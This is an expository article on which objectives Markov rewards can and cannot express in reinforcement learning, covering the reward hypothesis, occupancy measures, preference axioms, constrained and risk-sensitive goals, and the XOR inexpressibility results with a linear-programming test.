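# Objectives that Markov rewards cannot encode: constraints, risk, several goals, kept options and properties of sets of trajectories

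## Rewards, policies and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by taking actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Researchers express the task through the reward. In examples from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they teach a robot to walk by giving it a reward proportional to its forward motion, and to escape a maze by giving it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. The agent looks for the behaviour with the largest expected total reward.

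It is less obvious what reward to give at each step when a task concerns the chance of a bad outcome, what the agent could still do later, or how one run compares with another. The reward hypothesis holds that suitable rewards always exist, but theorems published since 2021 show that, under certain definitions of a task, no such rewards exist for some tasks.

### The decision process

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment then moves it to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low,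 go back to recharge. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it, and then somebody has to rescue the robot. Each can earns a reward of 1, and each rescue gives a reward of −3.

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states and, once a task is set, a reward. Everything except the reward makes up the environment. The Markov condition requires the state to include whatever in the past affects the future. Similarly, a Markov reward is a single number R(s, a, s′) that depends only on the latest transition, meaning the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The robot's penalty of 3 is Markov because a robot that searches with a low battery and ends up with a full one must have been rescued. A bonus for collecting a third can in a row would be Markov only if the state included a count of consecutive cans.

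One complete run of states and actions is a trajectory. Its return, G, adds up the rewards along the way and scales down the later ones:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps in the future counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and the discounted sum stays finite even if the run never ends.

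A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state ("search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low"). A history-dependent policy may also depend on what happened earlier ("recharge if the last two searches found nothing"). Both kinds can be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or randomised, with a set probability for each action. Because the environment and sometimes the policy involve chance, a policy produces a distribution of trajectories and therefore of returns. Its expected return, J(π) = E[G], is the average of those returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies only by J(π).

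### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then stops. The safe action returns 5. The risky action returns 11 or 0, each with probability 1/2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use these numbers for a case in which one might prefer the safe action although its mean is lower, 5 against 5.5. Let p be the probability with which a policy takes the risk. Its expected return is

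J = 5(1 − p) + 5.5p = 5 + 0.5p,

which rises steadily with p. Always gambling comes first and never gambling comes last, with a coin toss exactly halfway between them.

### Counting transitions

Expected return can also take a second form, and its limits are much easier to see there. The occupancy measure of a policy, m(π), lists for every transition the expected discounted number of times the policy makes it. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

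m(π)[s, a, s′] = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′).

A transition at the first step counts 1, one at the next step counts γ, and so on. The reward is also a list with one number per transition, and expected return follows in two lines:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

J(π) = Σ₍s, a, s′₎ R(s, a, s′) · m(π)[s, a, s′] = R · m(π)

The first line takes the expectation step by step. The second groups together, for each transition, all the steps at which it might occur. The result is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the rewards, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the safe-or-risky problem, the occupancy measure has entries 1 − p for the safe outcome, p/2 for the lucky gamble and p/2 for the unlucky one. The corresponding rewards are 5, 11 and 0, so the inner product is again 5 + 0.5p.

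The entries of m(π) always sum to 1/(1 − γ), because exactly one transition happens at each step. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof. With γ = 0.9 the total is 10. The choice between safe and risky contributes 1, and the other 9 come from an end state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward.

The most important property of J is that it is linear in m(π). J is still a straight line in p if any other three numbers replace 5, 11 and 0, so a Markov reward can rank these policies in only three ways: more risk is better, less risk is better, or all of them tie. Larger problems work the same way in more dimensions. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of all occupancy measures in a finite MDP as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. A reward defines a direction through that solid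 and ranks policies by how far along it their occupancy measures lie.

One can also recover a policy from an occupancy measure. The probability with which a stationary policy should take action a in state s is the count for a in s divided by the total count for s. In states that the policy never reaches, any choice will do. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates this as a theorem of Martin Puterman's. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) defines the same counts for policies with memory, and the division works for those too. It gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure and hence the same J under every Markov reward, so memory has no benefit when J is the only criterion.

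Suppose an agent returns to the same starting state after every outcome and faces the same choice between a safe and a risky option forever. One policy tosses a fair coin each time. Another tosses the coin once and repeats that first choice forever. Both make each transition equally often in expectation, so every Markov reward gives them the same expected return. The difference between them may still matter a lot under other criteria, because the policy that tosses once has a 50% chance of never gambling, while the policy that keeps tossing has no chance of this. At least one policy in such a pair must have memory, since Subramani and colleagues prove that stationary policies with equal occupancy measures have the same distribution over trajectories.

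### Inner and outer objectives

A designer can choose an objective other than the average return. Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen ways of stating an objective, including inner and outer objectives. An inner objective, E[f(G)], applies a function f to each trajectory's return G and then averages the results. An outer objective, f(E[G]), averages the returns and then applies f to that average.

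Applying the same f before or after taking the expectation can produce different rankings of policies. Let f(x) be 1 when x is at least 5, and 0 otherwise. If f is applied to the return of each run, a safe run and a lucky gamble each score 1, and an unlucky gamble scores 0. E[f(G)] is then the probability of ending with at least 5, which is 1 − p/2, so never gambling ranks first. With f(E[G]), f is applied to the mean return, 5 + 0.5p, which is never below 5, so every policy scores 1 and they all tie.

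Inner and outer objectives also treat lotteries between policies differently. If an agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, an inner objective gives the average of their two scores, because it is linear in the probabilities of trajectories (though not, in general, in the occupancy measure). An outer objective need not. For example, if we change the threshold in f to 5.25, never gambling scores 0 and always gambling scores 1. The coin toss between them has a mean of exactly 5.25, so it also scores 1 rather than 1/2.

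A strictly increasing outer function does not change the ranking of policies by expected return J. An outer function changes the ranking only if it is flat or decreasing somewhere, or if it combines several expected returns, as min(J₁, J₂) does for an agent with two rewards. Subramani and colleagues give an example of a function with flat stretches, which scores a policy 1 if a particular trajectory has probability at least one half, and 0 otherwise.

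### Three standards of expression

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. This separates what the task is from whether a reward conveys it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the same distinction in terms from linguistics. The reward is syntax, and on the reading they examine most closely, its meaning is a preference over policies, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. If Alice doubles every payoff in the safe-or-risky problem, J becomes 10 + p but the ranking of policies doesn't change, so the old and new rewards mean the same thing.

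Much of the dispute over reward is about how much of Alice's preference the reward must convey. The weakest standard in use requires only that the right policy be optimal in a given environment. Skalse and Abate show that any stationary deterministic policy can be made optimal with a reward of 0 when the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. They conclude that, on this standard, the question of whether a reward can express a task is rather trivial, at least for tasks that amount to one such policy. Abel and colleagues make it less trivial by letting Alice name a set of acceptable policies, each of which must do better under the reward than every policy outside the set.

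A stricter standard requires the reward to reproduce the entire policy ordering in that environment. For any two policies, J must be higher for the one Alice prefers, and equal if she is indifferent, with the states, actions and transition probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate adopt this standard because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the reward should also correctly rank the mediocre policies that training does find. Subramani and colleagues follow them. Abel and colleagues make a related point with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that idles at the start from one that walks into the fire, a difference Alice presumably cares about.

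It also matters which policies the ordering covers. Abel and colleagues order only deterministic policies. The safe-or-risky problem has two of those, and a reward can put either one first or tie them, so every possible ordering has a reward. Skalse and Abate include randomised policies, so there is a policy for every p between 0 and 1, and only the three straight-line rankings have a reward. Suppose Alice ranks never gambling first, always gambling second and everything in between last. A Markov reward can make never gambling optimal, but none can reproduce the rest of her ordering.

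The most demanding standard requires one reward to reproduce the right ordering in every environment with the same states and actions. The task must therefore supply an ordering for each environment. Say Alice wants Bob to gamble wherever he gets the chance. At even odds, the rewards 5, 11 and 0 give her the ordering she wants. If the gamble wins only two times in five, its mean is 4.4, J becomes 5 − 0.6p, and the same rewards rank the safe action first. She can fix this by giving the risky action a reward of 1 and the safe one 0, whatever happens next. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no single reward produces the right ordering in every environment in a collection, even though each environment has a reward that does so individually.

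Skalse and Abate call two objectives contingently equivalent if they order policies the same way under one particular set of transition probabilities, and robustly equivalent if they do so under all of them. They prefer robust equivalence where possible, because fitting a reward to one environment may require detailed knowledge of that environment, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that are still unknown.

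Subramani and colleagues use the phrase "in all environments" when they define what makes one way of stating objectives at least as expressive as another, but they let the designer pick a new reward for each environment. They apply the ordering standard to each environment separately, so a task can meet it in every environment even if no single reward would still work when the environment's probabilities change.

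## The case that a scalar reward can state any coherent goal

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that a goal can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar, a single number that the agent receives at each step, and that this is true of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Neither quoted phrase has a precise meaning, and most of the later work on the hypothesis consists of defining them.

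Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes a different claim. It suggests that intelligence and the abilities that go with it arise in the service of maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to be less hungry still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. The paper's example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every step before the end, and discovered new opening sequences.

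The reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as a reward, while "reward is enough" is the claim that pursuing a reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. The second claim could be true without the first if simple rewards in a rich world produced intelligence but some goals could not be expressed as rewards. Silver and colleagues think that scalar rewards can express a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes that a scalar is sufficient.

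### A reward for any chosen behaviour

The quickest argument for the reward hypothesis treats a goal as a desired behaviour. Let π* be any deterministic stationary policy. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give the agent a reward of +1 whenever it takes the action π* would take, and −1 otherwise. Following π* then gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, which is the maximum because no step's reward exceeds 1. A policy that departs from π* only at the first step gets 8. Skalse and Abate's reward of 0 and −1 works the same way.

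The construction is correct, but it assumes that the designer already knows the best policy. It also treats all mistakes alike. If π* recharges whenever the battery is low, the can-collecting robot loses as much reward by waiting with a low battery as by searching with one, although only searching risks a rescue. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) objects that defining goals by behaviour leaves an intelligent agent with little to work out, because the agent just executes the policy that defines its goal.

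### Preferences over what happens

The stronger argument starts from what Alice wants to happen. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a distribution might give a 90% chance of a history with three cans and a 10% chance of one with a rescue. The preference is defined without reference to the environment, which only determines which distributions the agent can bring about.

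Alice prefers one policy to another if, for all histories beyond some length, she prefers the distribution of histories that the first policy produces. A reward expresses her goal if comparing the policies' expected sums of reward, again for all histories beyond some length, ranks the policies in the same order. Her preference doesn't depend on the environment, so the same reward must work in every environment, which is the most demanding standard of expression.

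Such a reward exists only if the preference meets certain conditions, some of which long predate reinforcement learning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, under which a person choosing between uncertain outcomes acts as if maximising the expected value of some number.

Completeness means that Alice can compare any two distributions. She may be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but she cannot say they are impossible to compare. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.

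If Alice prefers an apple to a banana, independence requires her to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same chance of chocolate. Suppose a coin gives her chocolate on tails, and she can choose an apple or a banana for heads. Independence says she must choose the apple. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend this by imagining that the coin has landed but is still covered. If it shows tails, her choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, she would rather have chosen the apple, so she should choose the apple before looking.

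Continuity means that if A is best, C is worst and B is between them, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

One can also compute the utilities from these break-even points. In the safe-or-risky problem, the returns are 11, 5 and 0. Suppose Alice would swap a sure 5 for a gamble between 11 and 0 only if the chance of 11 were at least 70%. If 11 has a utility of 1 and 0 has a utility of 0, then 5 has a utility of 0.7. The even-odds gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5, so Alice plays safe. An agent that maximizes expected reward will do the same if it receives 0.7 for the safe outcome, 1 for the lucky one and 0 for the unlucky one. A defender of scalar reward can therefore reply that a preference for the safe action is not by itself a counterexample, because the original payoffs were the wrong rewards for Alice.

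Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks all distributions in the same order as the preference. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit.

### A reward that remembers everything

The four axioms already give a reward of a sort. Suppose that the history so far is h and the agent now makes transition t, which for Bowling and colleagues is an observation together with the action taken. Pay it the change in utility:

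r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. Adding up these rewards without discounting cancels the intermediate utilities and leaves the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty one. Maximising the expected sum of rewards is then the same as maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues say that, on their reading, the reward hypothesis then holds trivially, without further assumptions.

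However, r(t; h) depends on the entire past, so in general neither the agent nor an outside observer with limited memory could compute it. An agent with five possible transitions has 9,765,625 histories of length ten, and the axioms allow each one to have a utility unrelated to the rest. A Markov reward would need only five numbers, one for each transition. Preferences need some structure over time before a Markov reward can represent them.

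### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which is easiest to follow when γ = 1. In that case, the axiom compares two fair coin flips. In the first, the agent either recharges before a good shift of can collecting or goes straight into a bad one. In the second, it either recharges before the bad shift or goes straight into the good one. Both flips give a one-half chance of each shift and a one-half chance of a recharge. The axiom requires Alice to be indifferent between them, so she can't mind a delay to the good shift more than a delay to the bad one, or value a recharge more before a good shift than before a bad one.

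The general version changes the weights on the coins. It gives every transition t a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and requires that for all distributions A and B

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

where ~ means indifference and t·A means that t happens first and A follows. If one replaces each distribution by its utility and multiplies through by 1 + γ(t), this becomes

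u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t before any two prospects multiplies the gap between them by γ(t). If a good shift is 10 better than a bad one and γ(t) = 0.9, then the good shift is 9 better when both come after t.

The Markov reward follows quickly. The zero point of utility is free, so set the utility of the empty history ε to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of making transition t and then stopping. Now put a single history h in place of A, and ε in place of B:

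u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t) [u(h) − u(ε)]

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Applying the second line repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃).

If all the discounts are equal, this is the ordinary return G. Conversely, under any reward and discount of this form, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h. Setting the expressions for any two histories equal and rearranging gives back the axiom. Together, the two directions give the Markov reward theorem: a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount that may depend on the transition, represents it. The reward is unique apart from its unit.

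The fifth axiom excludes the bonus for a third can in a row. Say each can is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and three cans in a row earn 5 extra. One can is 1 better than one wait, and after a first can it is still 1 better, which makes γ(t) equal to 1. Two cans are 2 better than two waits, but after a first can they are 7 better because they earn the bonus. That would make γ(t) equal to 3.5, so no single value fits both comparisons.

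Bowling and colleagues answer this for cases where the designer and the agent are different parties. The designer may observe more than the agent does, and the axioms then apply to histories of the designer's observations. If Alice observes a running count of consecutive cans, the third can is a different transition from the first and can have its own reward. Using the designer's observations in this way is one way to enlarge the state.

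The theorem lets the discount vary from one transition to the next. A discount of 0 on the last transition of an episode stops later events from counting, and a discount of 1 everywhere gives a plain total. A policy with a higher average reward per step eventually gets ahead in total reward, so the theorem also covers part of what researchers want from average-reward objectives. But with a variable discount, the goal consists of two functions, r and γ, while Sutton's wording has a single signal. To send only one number per step, Bowling and colleagues let the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts first. Unless those discounts are all 1, the resulting number depends on more than the latest transition, so it isn't a Markov reward in the strict sense.

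Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds r and γ from Alice's choices. It sorts each transition t and its repetition t·t from worst to best, then finds the break-even point for each, which yields r(t) and u(t·t). By the recursion, u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so one can solve for γ(t) if r(t) isn't zero. With five transitions, Alice has to judge only ten short histories and the empty one.

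### Earlier sets of axioms

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already asked which preferences over time are rational. He gives seven axioms for preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, which he calls prospects. Four are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Another requires the agent to be indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour from the starting state. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's plan for what to do after an action to match its preferences once it has taken the action. The remaining axiom makes the distant future matter less and less in the long run.

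From these he derives almost the same recursion, except that the discount on a particular state and action may be greater than 1, provided that there is discounting in the long run. Earlier economists had ruled this out by considering an agent that repeats the same step forever, which would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't make the same opening pawn move twice in a game.

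Pitis also gives a counterexample to the usual constant discount. An agent walks along a cliff forever, and staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns values to several routes that include jumps, then looks for rewards in an MDP with one state for each path. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best choices give staying on two of the paths values of −30 and −20, which reverses their intended order. He proves that every other constant discount below 1 fails too, although the values he assigned satisfy all seven axioms.

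However, a constant discount can always reproduce the best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis sets the reward for an action to the utility of taking it and then acting optimally, minus γ times the expected optimal utility of the next state. The optimal policy then has its true utility, but worse policies may be ranked in the wrong order. He thinks this wrong ranking could be serious, because an agent may never find the optimal policy.

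Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need only one axiom beyond the original four. Memorylessness requires that if Alice prefers one future to another from some state, she still prefers it whatever happened on the way there. Together, the five axioms produce a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on all later rewards. Because of the multiplier, two choices with higher immediate rewards can total less than two with lower ones. Suppose route A gives a reward of 1 and multiplies later rewards by 0.1, while route B gives 0 and leaves later rewards unchanged. Both lead to a choice between 10 and 5. A followed by 10 totals 2, while B followed by 5 totals 5.

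To exclude such cases, they replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces every multiplier to be 1, so utility is the plain sum of rewards. A still stronger axiom covers goals where only the result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics. Under this axiom, the utility of a trajectory is the value of its last state minus the value of its first. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four original axioms, additivity is equivalent to their own axiom with γ = 1, and memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if the discount may exceed 1.

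### Constraints and risk

People violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in experiments, but Bowling and colleagues don't count this against the reward hypothesis, because they distinguish how people behave from the goals they would express. They consider constraints and risk harder cases, and they name the axioms that each violates.

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one expected sum while keeping another above a limit. Any distribution that respects the limit ranks above any that doesn't. Bowling and colleagues argue that such preferences can break both independence and continuity. Consider a taxi that maximises its expected fare subject to an average safety margin of at least 0:

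| Trip | Fare | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0 |
| Steady | 1 | 0 |
| Fast | 4 | −1 |
| Slow | 0 | +1 |

Direct beats fast, because fast breaks the constraint. Now mix each of them equally with slow. Direct and slow together average a fare of 1. Fast and slow average a fare of 2 with a margin of exactly 0, so this mixture is allowed and wins. Independence forbids that reversal. Continuity fails because steady ranks between direct and fast but has no break-even point. Any chance of fast, however small, makes a mixture of direct and fast worse than steady, and with no chance of fast the taxi simply has direct, which is better. (The continuity example that Bowling and colleagues print doesn't work as it stands, since it treats as forbidden a history that their independence example needs to be allowed.)

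They expect some readers to give up independence, so they also propose a weaker condition, sequential consistency. It requires that which continuations of a history are good doesn't change once that history has happened. The taxi violates this too. Suppose a coin toss either assigns it the slow trip or lets it choose between direct and fast. Before the toss, its best plan is to go fast if it gets the choice. If it then gets the choice and applies the constraint afresh, it has to go direct. Whether this change of plan is irrational is a separate dispute.

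Bowling and colleagues illustrate risk with an agent that maximises its mean return minus a penalty on the variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is 3 times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a return of 1, so it scores 1. This better policy has to remember the first reward. Under a Markov reward some memoryless policy is always optimal, so no Markov reward on the original states makes only the better policy optimal. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state fixes it.

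*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) attributes the problem to the independence axiom instead, citing the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that violates it. This is the better explanation for the variance penalty. A sure return of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75, but mixing each equally with a sure return of 2 changes the scores to 0.75 and about 1.19. This reverses the ranking, which independence forbids, and no amount of extra memory removes the reversal. With a larger state, a reward can make the right policy optimal but still cannot reproduce the whole ordering.

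Bowling and colleagues' diagnosis fits inner objectives, E[f(G)], much better. These are expected utilities of histories, so they satisfy the four original axioms and usually break only the fifth. Some satisfy the fifth too. For example, if G is an undiscounted sum of non-negative payoffs x and f(G) = 1 − e^(−G), which is risk-averse, then a reward of 1 − e^(−x) and a discount of e^(−x) for each transition satisfy the recursion exactly.

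### How its proponents read the theorem now

Bowling and colleagues list the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They describe this result as neither a simple affirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms. The completeness axiom alone rules out the goal of a designer who thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure.

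David Abel worked on both papers, and in 2026 he and Ho treat even the theorem's set-up as optional. They say it is natural to assume that preferring a policy means eventually preferring the outcomes it produces, but that this is only one choice. They also list other ways of stating goals that they think can express more than Markov reward can, including constraints, risk-sensitive objectives and strict rankings of several rewards. They include average reward, even though the 2023 theorem covers it in part, because they are comparing it with a Markov reward under ordinary discounting.

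## The case that some policy orderings have no reward

The opposing case starts from behaviour, whereas Bowling and colleagues' axioms are about preferences over what happens. In this case, a reward must reproduce Alice's whole ranking of policies, because learners seldom reach the best policy. Subramani and colleagues add that a ranking is the most fine-grained standard they know of, since sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones discards the order within each class. People also seem to judge whole policies. Abel and colleagues cite work by James MacGlashan and others, who found that the rewards people give a learning agent tend to depend on its entire policy, not just its current state.

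Bowling and colleagues reply that defining a goal by behaviour begs the question, because it leaves the agent little to work out. One can also rank policies in ways that reflect no preference about what happens. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, Alice accepts only a policy that takes a particular action in a state Bob never reaches. No reward can distinguish that policy from one that differs only in the unreachable state. But it is hard to see why Alice should care about the difference, and one of Pitis's axioms rules out such preferences.

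The reply holds for that example but not for the one in the next two subsections, which Alice can also state as a preference over outcomes.

### Mixtures of policies

Expected return is the inner product of the reward and the occupancy measure. Suppose the occupancy measure of a policy π₃ is a weighted average of those of π₁ and π₂, with weights λ and 1 − λ:

m(π₃) = λ m(π₁) + (1 − λ) m(π₂)

Taking the inner product of both sides with any reward R gives

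J(π₃) = λ J(π₁) + (1 − λ) J(π₂).

If π₁ and π₂ tie, then π₃ ties with them. If they don't tie, and λ is neither 0 nor 1, π₃ comes strictly between them. So if Alice ranks two policies equally but ranks some mixture of them higher or lower, her ranking has no Markov reward.

Some stationary policy always achieves such a mixture, but averaging the action probabilities generally doesn't produce it. If π₁ visits a state nine times as often as π₂, the even mixture gives π₁'s action probabilities a weight of 0.9 in that state and π₂'s a weight of 0.1.

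### Two choices that must differ

Suppose Bob chooses fish or meat at lunch and again at dinner, and Alice wants him to have one of each. The state includes which meal it is, but not what he ate earlier. There are four deterministic policies: FF (fish twice), FM (fish, then meat), MF and MM. Alice accepts FM and MF. This is a version of Abel and colleagues' main example, which they call XOR after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

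Assume that some reward makes FM and MF tie for best, each with an expected return of v. Now consider a policy that tosses a fair coin at each meal. It has fish at half of its lunches and half of its dinners, so its occupancy measure is halfway between those of FM and MF, and its expected return must also be v. But FF and MM average out to the same thing:

½ m(FM) + ½ m(MF) = ½ m(FF) + ½ m(MM)

So v = ½ J(FF) + ½ J(MM). Neither J(FF) nor J(MM) can exceed v, because v is the optimal value. If either were below v, the other would have to be above it, so both equal v. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

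Letting FM and MF have different returns doesn't help. Their returns always add up to J(FF) + J(MM), so FM and MF can't both have higher returns than FF and MM.

Abel and colleagues prove that the task stays inexpressible for every choice of transition probabilities and every discount factor. They argue that whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other. The same problem arises on a grid if Alice wants Bob to pick a direction and always move that way. If Bob may start on any square, and "always left" and "always right" tie for best, then both moves are optimal on every square, so switching between them is optimal too.

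The meal task can also be stated as a preference over days instead of policies. Alice could assign a utility of 1 to a day with one fish meal and one meat meal, and 0 to any other day, and maximise expected utility. Her preferences would satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but violate temporal γ-indifference, because after a fish lunch she prefers meat for dinner and after a meat lunch she prefers fish. The axiom allows an earlier event to weaken a preference between two prospects but not to reverse it. A better defence of reward is that the state should include what Bob had for lunch, in which case a Markov reward does exist.

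### Three kinds of task and a test for them

Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable deterministic policies. In the strict version, the acceptable policies must all tie for the highest return. In the looser version, their returns may differ as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. The second is a partial ordering of policies, which lets Alice leave some pairs unranked. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length, which lets her say, for example, that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is as good as reaching a halfway point within twenty.

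Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses, and XOR is an example of all three. The theorem shows that such tasks exist in some environments. In a later informal summary, Abel and Ho claim that they exist in any finite environment. This is too strong, because if Bob makes a single choice and then stops, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable actions.

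The looser version of the first kind allows more tasks. Suppose Alice objects only to having meat twice. No reward works in the strict version, because J(MM) = J(FM) + J(MF) − J(FF), so if the three acceptable policies tie, MM ties with them. In the looser version, a reward of 1 for each fish meal is enough.

One can find out whether a task has a reward by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the rewards. Since expected return is linear in them, "these two policies tie" is a linear equation and "this policy beats that one by at least ε" is a linear inequality. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure has four steps:

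1. List the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require the acceptable policies to tie, and to beat each fringe policy by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards with the largest possible ε. If it is positive, those rewards express the task. If not, no reward does.

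Comparing the acceptable policies with the fringe is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its expected return. Starting from an unacceptable policy, these changes must pass through the fringe before reaching an acceptable policy. So the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy, which the acceptable policies already beat. In the meal problem, FF and MM are the fringe, and the constraints require J(FM) + J(MF) to exceed J(FF) + J(MM) by at least 2ε. The two sums are equal, so ε can't be positive.

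The method takes time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, but the description can be huge. A four-by-three grid with one wall, two end squares and four moves has 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies, and a complete ranking must include all of them. The polynomial time bound also assumes that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues show that when rewards must come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and probably none exists.

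They tried the method on that grid, which has a goal square and a fire square. Each move slips sideways 35% of the time. They chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. Both never steer towards the fire from a neighbouring square and rely on slips to make progress. Linear programming found a reward for this pair, and a standard learning algorithm trained on it quickly learned one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent learned slightly different behaviour, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

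### How often random tasks have a reward

Abel and colleagues also estimated what fraction of sets of acceptable policies have a reward. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets and ran the linear program on each. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the sets and how much the policies within a set differed. By default, the environments had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies.

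In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward. The looser version of the task was expressible more often than the strict one. Larger sets and sets of very different policies were expressible less often. Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks aren't limited to contrived cases, but warn that the trends may be specific to their environments.

The experiment drew its sets of policies at random, and this strongly affects the result. The proof about the fringe also implies that if a set has a reward, any policy in it can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. A set of two policies can therefore have a reward only if the two differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, and each differs in exactly one state from 8 of the other 80, so at most one random pair in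 ten can have a reward. Designers don't choose policies at random, and a task such as "reach the goal" tends to accept policies that resemble each other. The experiment shows that most possible pairs have no reward, but it doesn't measure how often a designer will want one of them.

### One task in several environments

If Bob might end up in any of several environments, Alice can put the constraints for all of them into one linear program, which finds a common reward if one exists. Abel and colleagues use two small environments to prove that a common reward may not exist.

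In the proof, Bob starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, action a₁ keeps him where he is and a₂ takes him to the other room. In the second environment, the two actions swap effects. Alice accepts policies that take a₁ in room 1 and a₂ in room 2. These policies bring Bob to room 1 and keep him there in the first environment, but bring him to room 2 and keep him there in the second, so a reward that depends only on the room can't be right for both environments.

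But a reward that also depends on the action works in both environments if it gives +1 for the accepted action and −1 for the other. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only rewards on states, and they suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on more than the state.

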